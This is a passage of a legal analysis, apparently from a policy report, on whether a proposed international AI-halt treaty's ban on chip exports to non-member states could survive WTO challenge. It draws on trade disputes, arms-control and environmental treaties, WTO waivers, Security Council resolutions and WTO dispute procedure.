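The exclusion of shrimp caught without harming turtles is closest to Country A's position. The Appellate Body found this exclusion hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles, and inferred that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its rules. If a data centre in Country A accepted the same inspections as one in a treaty state and the suppliers still refused to sell to it, a panel could easily infer that the suppliers cared more about getting Country A to sign the treaty than about the danger.

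The United States kept Section 609 but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a programme that was "comparable in effectiveness", even if its trawlers did not use the devices. Officials had to consider local fishing conditions, explain any preliminary refusal and invite a response. They also began admitting shrimp from uncertified countries if it had been caught with the devices.

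Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States should have concluded an international agreement before imposing a ban, and that the standards were still American. The WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments in its compliance ruling of October 2001. It reasoned that a duty to conclude an agreement would give every negotiating country a veto. The United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement, and to put comparable energy and resources into its negotiations with different groups of countries. It had done so by proposing elements of a treaty for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia in 1998, taking part in conferences in Malaysia and Australia, and helping to negotiate a regional memorandum in 2000. The ban remained lawful only as long as those efforts continued.

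Country A therefore could not defeat the ban simply by refusing to sign the halt treaty. But it could object if it had never had a fair chance to negotiate, which could be a problem for MIRI's plan because the two superpowers would set the terms first. The coalition would need to consult possible buyers before cutting off their chips, and keep talking to them afterwards.

Under the 2001 ruling, the suppliers could still set a strict limit on training and demand thorough inspections, as long as Country A could meet the standard in its own way, perhaps through a domestic law and a separate inspection agreement. Country A would be wise to apply before suing, because Malaysia had never asked for certification under the new guidelines, and the Appellate Body declined to speculate about whether Malaysia would have received it.

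### Does the reasoning apply to exports?

The membership condition restricts exports, whereas US – Shrimp concerned imports, but Article XX does not distinguish between the two, and panels have applied it to exports. In China – Raw Materials, for example, China argued that its restrictions on exports of coke and other materials protected health by reducing pollution from their production. The panel applied the ordinary necessity test and rejected the argument because China had not shown that the restrictions would do enough to protect health.

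An export ban on AI chips is more closely linked to its aim than the US ban on shrimp imports was, which helps the suppliers' case. The imported shrimp did not itself harm turtles, and the United States was using access to its market to influence how people fished elsewhere. A laboratory needs AI chips to build the dangerous system, so a supplier that withholds them is refusing to contribute to the harm.

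But an export ban can hurt its target more than an import ban. A Malaysian company that loses the American market can sell its shrimp in Japan, while Country A would have nowhere else to buy ASML's most advanced machines. In 1998 the Appellate Body noted that a short adjustment period was harder on exporters who had to find new markets, and a panel could apply the same reasoning to buyers who had no other supplier. Harm to trade also counts against a measure when a panel decides whether it is necessary.

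Export bans also raise a suspicion of protectionism, though a different one. The suppliers' chipmakers would lose sales, which suggests that the motive is genuine. But the suppliers' AI companies would have more chips available at home and fewer foreign competitors. Country A would point to those companies if it argued that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

### The Montreal Protocol

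In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosols. *Article 4*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. Amendments later extended the bans to other chemicals. Parties only have to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals "to the fullest practicable extent", so a coalition that banned exports of chipmaking machines would go further than the protocol.

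Under the exemption in paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if their meeting determines that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and trade rules, and if it has submitted data to prove this. The requirement to follow the trade rules stops an exempt country from passing chemicals on to a country that is not complying. A halt treaty would need the same protection against resale from Country A to Country B.

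The parties have used the exemption many times. *Decision IV/17B* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) exempted Colombia from the start of 1993 until the protocol took effect there, because Colombia was already complying and had submitted its data. *Decision IV/17C* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) provisionally exempted other non-parties from the export bans if they submitted a declaration and supporting data by 31 March 1993. *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) lists later exemptions for countries that had not yet accepted an amendment, including Belgium, Poland, Tajikistan and Kenya.

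According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), a sub-group of the drafters examined whether the trade measures were compatible with the GATT. Its provisional conclusion depended on the parties clearly demonstrating that the measures were not "arbitrary" or "unjustifiable", terms used in Article XX's opening clause.

No country has brought a WTO complaint that would test the protocol's trade rules. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives the fullest explanation. By then the protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 countries outside it had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant production or consumption of the chemicals. Governments were also reluctant to attack a treaty that so many of them had signed, and a country that complied without joining was exempt from the restrictions, so it had nothing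 to complain about. The OECD concluded that, because of this exemption, any discrimination was "not based on membership of a treaty per se".

The OECD suggested that a panel might presume such widely accepted measures to be valid. Five chip suppliers could not expect the same presumption for a new treaty that many large countries had refused to join. The ozone rules could still produce a dispute. All countries had ratified the protocol by 2009, but it was amended again in 2016 to cover gases that warm the climate. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* counted 50 parties that had not yet ratified this amendment and noted that the rules on non-parties had become relevant again.

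The protocol's trade measures had more than one aim, much like MIRI's chip clause. The OECD says they were meant to persuade every country to join and to stop factories from moving to countries outside the protocol. Brack, who wrote a history of the protocol's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Other governments did not consider the measures illegitimate for trying to attract members, perhaps because any country that controlled its chemicals could avoid the restrictions.

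The protocol's success does not prove that trade bans alone will bring states into a treaty. Countries with large domestic markets could have made the chemicals themselves, and the OECD considers financial assistance crucial in persuading some of them to join. Richer parties agreed to provide $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. A halt coalition might encourage states to join by offering shared computing power or access to safe AI services. Under the ruling in US – Shrimp, it would need to offer comparable help to all the countries it asked to comply.

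### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for the membership condition. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to the danger they pose and their civilian uses:

- **Schedule 1** covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Parties may transfer them only to other parties, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
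- **Schedule 2** includes ingredients for such weapons that industry also uses in modest amounts. One is thiodiglycol, which can go into ink or mustard gas. Since April 2000, parties have been able to trade these chemicals only with each other.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Parties may sell them to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for peaceful purposes and will not go to anyone else.

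A state must join the Chemical Weapons Convention to gain access to Schedule 2 chemicals, even if it shows that it has no chemical weapons and accepts inspections. This gives chip suppliers a precedent for a strict membership condition on goods with civilian uses.

No WTO ruling has tested the restriction. Very few states remain outside the convention, although two of them, Egypt and Israel, are WTO members. The trade they lose is small, since their companies can often buy substitutes or the finished products. A government that sued would also have to explain publicly why it wanted ingredients for chemical weapons while staying outside the treaty that bans those weapons. The exporting states could also rely on the security exception.

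AI chips resemble the chemicals in Schedule 3 more than those in Schedule 2, because most buyers want them for ordinary business and the trade is very large. The convention's drafters chose certificates over a ban for such goods. The suppliers could reasonably reply that a certificate gives little assurance when a buyer can secretly change what a chip computes. But that is a reason to demand inspections, which Country A could accept without joining the treaty.

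### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal body of 48 governments that coordinate nuclear exports. Since 1992 its guidelines have generally allowed sales of reactors, fuel and similar items to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer has an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that allows inspections of all its nuclear material. The buyer does not have to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or to the group.

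Brazil met the suppliers' main condition, a full inspection agreement, four years before it joined the NPT. It brought the agreement into force together with Argentina in 1994 and joined the treaty in 1998. Country A would likewise ask to qualify for exports by accepting inspections without joining the halt treaty.

The group is stricter about plants and equipment that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Under its guidelines since 2011, suppliers should sell these only to states that have joined the NPT and are complying with it. Such equipment can produce bomb material for decades. A halt coalition could cite this rule if it applied stricter rules to chipmaking machines than to chips, as MIRI's draft does.

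In 2008 the group exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, from the requirement for inspections of all its nuclear material. India had agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme and open them to IAEA inspection. Pakistan, also outside the NPT, has received no such exemption. If a halt coalition made a special arrangement for one powerful non-party, it could expect other non-parties to object that refusing their requests was arbitrary.

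India, Israel and Pakistan are WTO members, and none has obtained a WTO ruling on the guidelines. Each government decides on its own exports, so a complainant would have to challenge a particular refusal. The refusing government could then invoke the wording in Article XXI on fissionable materials, which protects nuclear suppliers but not chip suppliers.

| Arrangement | What suppliers restrict | What a non-party must do | Resemblance to the membership condition |
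|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them | Comply with the limits and submit data | Moderate, because compliance is enough |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedules 1 and 2 | Weapons agents and sensitive ingredients | Join | Very close |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | Common industrial chemicals | Certify peaceful use | Slight |
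| Nuclear Suppliers Group, general rule | Reactors, fuel and related items | Accept inspections of all nuclear material | Moderate, because inspections are enough |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, enrichment and reprocessing | Plants, equipment and technology | Join the NPT and comply with it | Close |

Treaties that restrict trade with non-parties show that governments have long accepted such restrictions, but nobody has tested them before a WTO panel. WTO members granted a formal waiver for the Kimberley Process, which restricts trade in rough diamonds with non-participants, rather than rely on that acceptance.

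### Making compliance the condition

A halt treaty could keep its ban on exports to non-parties and add an exemption modelled on paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol's Article 4. A non-party would qualify if it forbade frontier training, admitted inspectors to its large data centres, reported its chips and controlled their resale. The standard would be as strict as the one for parties. Under US – Shrimp, the coalition could then argue that it required comparable protection rather than treaty membership.

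The exemption would also give Country A the same route as Taiwan, which also has not signed. Without the exemption, a panel would have good reason to call the difference in treatment arbitrary. In Retreaded Tyres, Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc from an import ban because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against it. The Appellate Body found the discrimination unjustifiable because that reason had nothing to do with protecting health. A coalition that favoured some countries would need a reason connected with the danger of AI, and inspections provide one.

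Country B would gain nothing from the exemption while it was building frontier AI. The suppliers could cite that conduct as their reason for refusing to sell it chips, and Country B could not claim that "the same conditions" prevailed there as in the states that had stopped. The suppliers' defence would still depend on persuading a panel that the danger was real.

The procedure for granting the exemption would need to be designed as carefully as the standard. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could initially veto any sale of chipmaking equipment. If either could reject a complying state without giving reasons, the exemption would repeat the faults of the first shrimp scheme. Applicants should get published criteria, a chance to answer objections, a deadline for the decision and written reasons for any refusal.

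States that could get chips by complying with the treaty without signing it would still have reasons to join, though supporters of a halt may worry that fewer would. Until they joined, these states would bear the treaty's main burdens without a vote on its rules, and the coalition could reserve its shared computing clusters for members. Colombia and Brazil both complied first and joined later. If some states never signed but stopped frontier training under inspection, the coalition would still have achieved its purpose in those countries.

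A stronger objection is that a non-party could accept inspections, stockpile chips and then expel the inspectors. The coalition could reduce that risk by selling chips in stages and requiring a binding agreement with a long notice period for withdrawal. For lithography machines, it might insist on treaty membership, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for enrichment equipment. But parties can also withdraw from a treaty and keep their machines. If Country A offered equally binding and long-lasting commitments without signing the treaty, the coalition would have to explain to a panel how Country A's signature would improve safety.

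## Waivers, Security Council resolutions and conflicts between treaties

The suppliers could try to make their chip ban lawful before anyone sues by getting other governments to approve it. WTO members can waive the rules that the membership condition breaches, as they did for a similar ban on trade in diamonds. The UN Security Council could also oblige every UN member to restrict chips, which would bring the ban within paragraph (c) of the security exception. But Country B or its allies could probably block a waiver, and any permanent member of the Council could veto a resolution. The halt treaty cannot override Country A's WTO rights by itself, because Country A has not agreed to it.

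### How a WTO waiver works

The WTO's founding agreement lets members suspend an obligation in "exceptional circumstances". Feichtner (2008), in *The Waiver Power of the WTO*, found that members had never defined the phrase and that it had not restricted them in practice. They adopted 138 waivers and extensions between 1995 and September 2002. The largest group let governments adopt new customs codes before updating their tariff commitments. A halt coalition would find it much easier to show exceptional circumstances than to prove an emergency in international relations.

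Getting a waiver approved is the harder part. A request concerning goods goes to the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods, which has up to 90 days to consider it. The General Council, where all members sit, can then grant the waiver. Approval formally requires three-quarters of the membership, as does the authoritative interpretation that the United States wants. In 1995, however, members agreed to seek consensus first and to vote only if they could not reach it. According to Feichtner, they have granted waivers only by consensus since the WTO began, although any member may still ask for a vote.

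Every waiver must have an end date. If it lasts more than a year, members review it annually and may change or end it. Tribunals read waivers narrowly, so a waiver that mentioned only AI chips would not cover chipmaking machines. Even with a waiver in place, a member can still complain that a measure harms it without breaching the rules. Country A might get compensation that way, but not a ruling that the ban was illegal.

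### The Kimberley Process

Rebel movements in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons by selling rough diamonds. In 2000, African diamond producers started the Kimberley Process, in which governments, companies and campaign groups worked out how to keep these "conflict diamonds" off the market. Under the resulting scheme, adopted in November 2002, each shipment of rough diamonds between participants needs a certificate that it contains no conflict diamonds, and participants should not trade rough diamonds with non-participants.

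Some participating governments doubted that the ban on outsiders was compatible with the GATT. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver that same month. By February 2003 the request covered eleven members, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, which are also suppliers in the test case. They wanted legal certainty for their national laws, according to Rediff's *WTO waiver for Kimberly norm on diamond trade* (2003).

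The General Council granted the waiver in May 2003 and backdated it to the start of the scheme. Notes to the American diamond law on govinfo, the US government's publications site, record the two most recent renewals in this table:

| General Council decision | Period covered |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 | 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2006 |
| 15 December 2006 | To 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2018 |
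| July 2018 | 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2024 |

The General Council's December 2024 agenda included a request for a further extension (Government of Canada, *Statements of Canada*, 2024).

The waiver suspends the first paragraphs of Articles I, XI and XIII, the three GATT articles that the membership condition would breach. It applies to measures necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. Members that did not request the waiver can opt in by notifying the WTO, which would suit a halt treaty whose membership was expected to grow. Hong Kong allows registered traders to export rough diamonds only to places where the scheme is in effect or that it otherwise permits. When Hong Kong reported this restriction, it cited the waiver as its legal justification, according to the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5105 (v.7)*.

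The U.S. Clean Diamond Trade Act could take effect only while either a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in force, as President George W. Bush explained in a letter reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003). He certified that there was a waiver. A supplier could write the same requirement into its chip law, but the ban would then lapse if the waiver did.

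Asking for a waiver did not amount to admitting a breach. Feichtner reports that most legal writers thought the general or security exceptions would have justified the diamond ban even without a waiver. She was less sure, because non-participants had no chance to prove by other means that their diamonds were conflict-free. She also thought the main purpose of a complete ban was to increase participation, and Article XX does not recognise wide membership as an aim in itself. Country A would make both arguments against a ban on chips.

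### Would members grant a waiver for chips?

The diamond waiver faced unusually little opposition. The UN General Assembly had unanimously called for action against conflict diamonds in 2000, and the scheme's participants handled the vast majority of the trade. A government that objected would have seemed to be defending rebel armies. The economic stakes were also small for most countries, whereas almost every country wants AI chips.

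The scheme also differs from a treaty that states join by signing, because its rules are not legally binding and participants can treat a country as an outsider if its controls fall below the minimum standard. Access to the diamond trade therefore depends on how a country controls its diamonds. A halt coalition could cite the waiver with more confidence if it likewise made access to chips depend on a buyer's compliance, as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals.

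Country B would almost certainly object to a waiver for the ban in the test case, which would prevent consensus. The suppliers could then demand a vote, but that would break with decades of practice, and 42 members could defeat the waiver by voting no or staying away. The middle-power draft measures its coalition by economic output and population, but each WTO member has one vote regardless of either.

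Small states would therefore have bargaining power. Many existing waivers help poorer countries by letting richer ones offer them lower tariffs. The Canadian statement lists several that were under review in 2024, including one for American trade preferences for Africa. A waiver for the membership condition would instead let the coalition withhold chips from countries outside the treaty. The coalition would have to offer those countries something in return, perhaps access to monitored computing clusters or a way to buy chips without signing. If such a route existed, Country A might have no reason to object, although Country B still would.

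Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that binding rules could deny chips to states that do not participate. He thinks a small group of countries could agree on such rules faster than the whole world could, but that other governments might not accept them as legitimate. He would therefore open the agreement to every state and commit its founders to a global one. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in their 1990 chemical weapons accord, three years before the global convention. An open agreement with such a commitment would help a coalition win votes at the WTO, where it would need support well beyond its own members.

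A halt that lasted for decades would also need its waiver renewed repeatedly. The diamond waivers ran for four years and then six years at a time. If the coalition relied on consensus, Country B could block any renewal, and the suppliers would then have to fall back on the exceptions in Articles XX and XXI. But even a temporary waiver could give the coalition a few years to show that its inspections worked and that it treated peaceful buyers fairly.

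Feichtner argues that waivers have a more general advantage, because clashes between trade rules and other international aims usually reflect conflicts between interests, which governments are better placed than panels to settle. That description fits the halt treaty well, since countries would be asked to give up some economic opportunities to reduce a danger whose size experts dispute. But WTO members have no obligation to be fair to small buyers when they negotiate, so Country A might get a worse deal from them than from a panel.

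### A binding Security Council resolution

If the Security Council ordered states to withhold chips, the suppliers could rely on Article XXI(c), which protects "any action" a member takes to meet its peace and security obligations under the UN Charter. Chapter VII of the Charter allows the Council to identify a threat to peace and require states to cut trade. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 of the Charter gives their Charter obligations priority over conflicting obligations in other treaties, including the GATT.

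A Security Council resolution would give the suppliers the strongest legal protection available. They would not have to prove an emergency or a military buyer, and a trade panel would be very unlikely to question the Council's finding of a threat. The European Studies Unit (University of Liège)'s *Introduction to International Strategic Trade Control Regimes* cites two earlier Council embargoes, on arms for Libya in 2011 and on goods and technology for North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006.

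Those embargoes named particular countries, but the Council can also impose general duties. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. The duties applied even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution could require every state to prohibit superintelligence research and control its AI chips.

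However, Resolution 1540 is a poor model for the membership condition. It left governments to design their own export controls and did not require them to refuse sales to states outside the weapons treaties. If a resolution on AI were equally general, Country A would argue that refusing chips to its hospitals went beyond what the Council required. The suppliers would be safer if the resolution expressly banned sales to non-parties, or to states that refused inspections. The Council might also order all UN members to accept the halt and its inspections. Country A would then have the same duties as the treaty's parties, and suppliers would have much less reason to deny it chips.

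A resolution that only recommended a ban would not be enough under Article XXI(c). According to a 2025 draft resolution of the UN General Assembly, the Security Council's Resolution 1459 "strongly supported" the Kimberley scheme. But neither body made participation compulsory, so Feichtner doubts that Article XXI(c) would have covered the diamond ban. She notes that the provision permits "any action" once a state has an obligation, so a panel should be strict about whether the obligation exists. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn disagreed and thought the provision did justify the ban. Feichtner's reading fits the text better, because a state that acts on a recommendation does so by choice. For chips, a recommendation would be more useful as evidence of an emergency under paragraph (b).

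Taiwan is not a UN member, so it has no obligations under the Charter, and the wording of paragraph (c) does not easily fit its export restrictions. A panel might be reluctant to rule against Taiwan for following a global embargo, but Taiwan should also prepare a defence under paragraph (b) or Article XX.

The main obstacle is political, because a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Country B could veto the resolution if it is one of those five, and otherwise it may have an ally among them that would. MIRI's plan has the best chance because the United States and China would both support it, although Russia could still veto the resolution. The middle-power draft would begin without either superpower, and the states it is mainly meant to restrain could veto a resolution backing it.

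### The Secretary-General's call

The closest current step towards a global agreement is a proposal by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

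Verification is also central to a halt treaty, and Guterres had warned in September that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But he did not propose a halt, and in Barbados he said the aim was not to stop innovation. His call also creates no obligation under the Charter. Even if governments agreed on the framework in time, the suppliers could not rely on it under Article XXI(c) unless the Security Council made it binding. A year would be very fast for such a negotiation, since Baker notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

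The Barbados summit also showed how poorer countries might react to a chip ban. Participants wanted governments, companies and charities to create shared regional pools of AI processors, so that every country had basic computing power. A coalition could supply such pools under inspection, but refusing to sell to non-parties would do the opposite of what these countries asked for. President Macron of France came closer to proposing the membership condition when he argued in a video message that access to markets should require agreement to the principles of the Paris Call, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety.

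Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and American support is doubtful. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke about AI risks in September after President Trump played them down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump brought together technology executives that month, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. A government that prefers self-regulation is unlikely to vote for a compulsory global chip embargo.

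### Whether the halt treaty could override the GATT

When two treaties conflict, the later one often prevails, so the suppliers might argue that a new halt treaty displaces older trade rules. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this only between states that have joined both. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Three articles matter here:

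- **Article 30** deals with successive treaties on the same subject. Between a state that has joined both treaties and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they have in common governs. For the suppliers and Country A, that is the GATT.
- **Article 34** provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent.
- **Article 41** lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves, but only if they leave the other parties' rights intact and do not defeat the treaty's purpose. An agreement to cut off Country A fails the first of these conditions.

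A Security Council resolution would avoid this problem, because Country A consented in advance to the Council's decisions when it joined the UN.

The halt treaty could do more among its own parties, who might promise not to sue each other over chip controls. With such a promise, a party that could not buy lithography machines under MIRI's draft would have given up its right to complain. An early draft from If Anyone Builds It commits parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in non-parties. A supplier might read this as a promise not to support Country A's case, but WTO tribunals would want much clearer wording.

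In Peru – Agricultural Products (2015), Guatemala challenged extra duties that Peru charged on some food imports. Peru replied that the duties were allowed under a free trade agreement that the two countries had signed but that had not yet entered into force. The Appellate Body required a clear promise to give up the right to sue and found that Guatemala had made none. Its reasoning also suggested that members could give up that right only for specific disputes. It refused to treat the agreement as a change to WTO rules between the two countries, because the WTO has its own procedures for amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements, and these take priority over Article 41 of the Vienna Convention.

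This ruling makes it uncertain whether a WTO panel would enforce even a well-drafted promise between treaty parties not to bring a complaint. If a party complained anyway, a panel might hear the case and leave the others to seek a remedy under the halt treaty. In practice, a government that valued its chip supply would probably keep its promise.

The suppliers also could not get a panel to leave Country A's complaint to the halt treaty's own dispute procedure. Mexico tried a similar argument in Mexico – Soft Drinks (2006), where the United States challenged a tax on drinks sweetened with anything other than cane sugar. Mexico said it was responding to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and that a NAFTA tribunal should resolve the whole dispute. The Appellate Body held that a WTO panel may not simply decline a case that is properly before it. It also refused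 to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, because WTO tribunals do not judge disputes under other treaties. Country A has a stronger claim to a hearing than the United States had, since it cannot use the halt treaty's procedure.

The suppliers might instead call their ban a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Lawyers disagree about whether a WTO member can use this defence when the breach was unrelated to trade. The defence would fail against Country A in any case, because declining to sign a treaty is not a breach and a countermeasure may target only the state responsible for one. Country B would be a possible target only if its AI programme broke an existing obligation, such as a duty not to cause serious harm to other countries.

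The halt treaty could still influence how a panel interprets the GATT, as environmental agreements did in US – Shrimp. Feichtner suggests that a panel could take the Kimberley rules into account when deciding whether a restriction between participants was necessary. A widely supported halt treaty might persuade a panel that the danger was serious, but the panel would have less reason to use the treaty against a country that had rejected it.

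### Whether pressure to join is unlawful

Country A might also argue that the suppliers were coercing it. Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative, for example by threatening a minister. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Neither article mentions economic pressure.

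The omission was deliberate. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen countries proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make many treaties uncertain, since states often bargain from unequal positions. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the conference instead adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in treaty-making. If Country A signed to get chips, its signature would therefore be valid. But if members of the middle-power coalition obtained the signature by unlawfully threatening force, such as bombing Country A's data centres, the treaty would be void for Country A.

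In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that US economic pressure on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo. The court found that the United States did break the rule by supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government. It added that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific legal obligation requires it. Refusing to sell one kind of product is considerably milder than a full embargo.

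The opposing view relies on how the same judgment defines intervention. The court said a state may not use coercion over choices that another state is entitled to make freely, including its foreign policy, and joining a treaty is such a choice. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations also says no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. Country A could add that Nicaragua could find other trading partners, whereas nobody outside the coalition can supply the most advanced lithography machines.

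This argument is respectable but unlikely to succeed. General Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves, and governments routinely attach political conditions to trade and aid. The Chemical Weapons Convention already denies some industrial chemicals to countries that stay outside it. The argument would be stronger against the full economic isolation in the middle-power draft, which could threaten a country's ability to feed and employ its people. Even lawful pressure can backfire, and a halt coalition would eventually need Country B's cooperation. Kondrashov argues that sweeping American restrictions on Iran and Russia undermined the talks to revive the Iran nuclear deal.

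The Nicaragua judgment also helps Country A in one respect. The court held that the American embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua. That treaty had a security exception, but without the words "which it considers", so the court decided for itself that the embargo was not necessary. The GATT gives the suppliers more freedom on that point, but like the 1956 treaty, it can make an otherwise lawful refusal to trade unlawful. Country A would therefore do better to complain about a breach of the GATT than about coercion.

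## What happens when a non-member brings a case

Country A could probably win a ruling against the chip ban, but the ruling might have no legal effect. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan could each block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The European Union and Japan have promised not to block rulings this way in disputes with certain other WTO members, and Country A could join that group. It would then have a good chance of winning an enforceable ruling against the European Union and Japan on chipmaking machines, but it wants finished chips for its data centres.

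### The steps and how long they take

Under WTO rules, Country A can request a panel if sixty days of consultations with a supplier fail to settle the dispute. The supplier can block the first request, as the United States did in November 2026 when Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A second request succeeds unless every member, including Country A, agrees to refuse it.

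Refusing consultations does not protect a supplier from a case either. The European Union declined consultations with Russia over its carbon charge on imports, citing the war in Ukraine, and Russia requested a panel anyway (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)).

If Country B also sued, a single panel should hear both complaints where feasible. Country A might not welcome that, since its case depends on showing how little it has in common with Country B, a rival of the suppliers. But it could insist on a separate report.

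WTO members adopt a panel report within sixty days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. The losing supplier then gets a "reasonable period" to comply. If it misses the deadline, Country A can ask it to negotiate compensation. After twenty days without a deal, Country A can request permission to retaliate by suspending some of its WTO obligations towards the supplier, for example by raising tariffs on the supplier's goods.

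Most of these steps take much longer than the rules intend:

| Stage | Official limit or guideline | Average, 1995–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before a panel request | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | 4.3 months |
| Period for compliance | No more than 15 months | 9.7 months if the parties agree on it, 11.5 if an arbitrator sets it |
| Second panel, if the parties dispute compliance | 90 days | 13.2 months |

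At these speeds, Country A would wait about three years before a supplier had to comply, and more than four if they then disagreed about whether the supplier had complied.

Country A would get no compensation for the chips it could not buy in the meantime. WTO remedies apply only to the future, and a panel cannot order a supplier to suspend the ban while the case continues. A supplier could therefore keep the ban until the last day of the compliance period without owing anything. Ecuador, for example, won a case against the European Union's banana import rules in the 1990s and obtained the right to retaliate, but the Union did not finally change its system until 2011. Ecuador never received compensation for the sales it had lost.

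Retaliation would also be awkward. The rules limit it to the level of the harm, which arbitrators usually estimate from the exports the complainant has lost. Country A would have lost imports instead, so an arbitrator would have to estimate the value of a data centre it could not build. Higher tariffs on Dutch or Japanese goods would raise prices for Country A's own consumers.

If tariffs would be ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough, the rules allow retaliation under a different agreement. Country A might ask for permission to stop protecting some Dutch or Japanese patents and copyrights. Ecuador got such permission against the European Union but never used it. The threat could worry a supplier country's companies more than tariffs would, although access to ASML's patents would not be enough for Country A to build a lithography machine.

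### Appeals that nobody can hear

Once a party appeals, WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is complete. Without an adopted report, no compliance period starts and Country A cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

The United States caused the Appellate Body's vacancies by blocking appointments, and it still blocks them. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused for the 102nd time. It said the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never negotiated, and recalled 56 examples it had identified from 2000 to 2019. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the body to remain inoperative for years.

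Losing governments often block rulings this way. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them into the void, and the defending government filed 17 of those appeals. A complainant that loses has little reason to appeal, because nobody can reverse the panel's decision. One party appealed into the void in about four-fifths of the 22 disputes where the parties had no standing agreement to arbitrate appeals. The United States did so eight times. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* reports 32 blocked rulings by April 2025, citing the WTO.

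The rulings on American steel and aluminium tariffs and on the Hong Kong labelling rule have been on hold since the United States appealed them in January 2023. The United States therefore has no duty to change either policy, and the complainants have no right to retaliate. President Trump doubled the steel tariff to 50% in 2025.

The same thing happened in 2026. On 30 January, a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act that rewarded companies for using American components (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). By the following month, Washington had appealed (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

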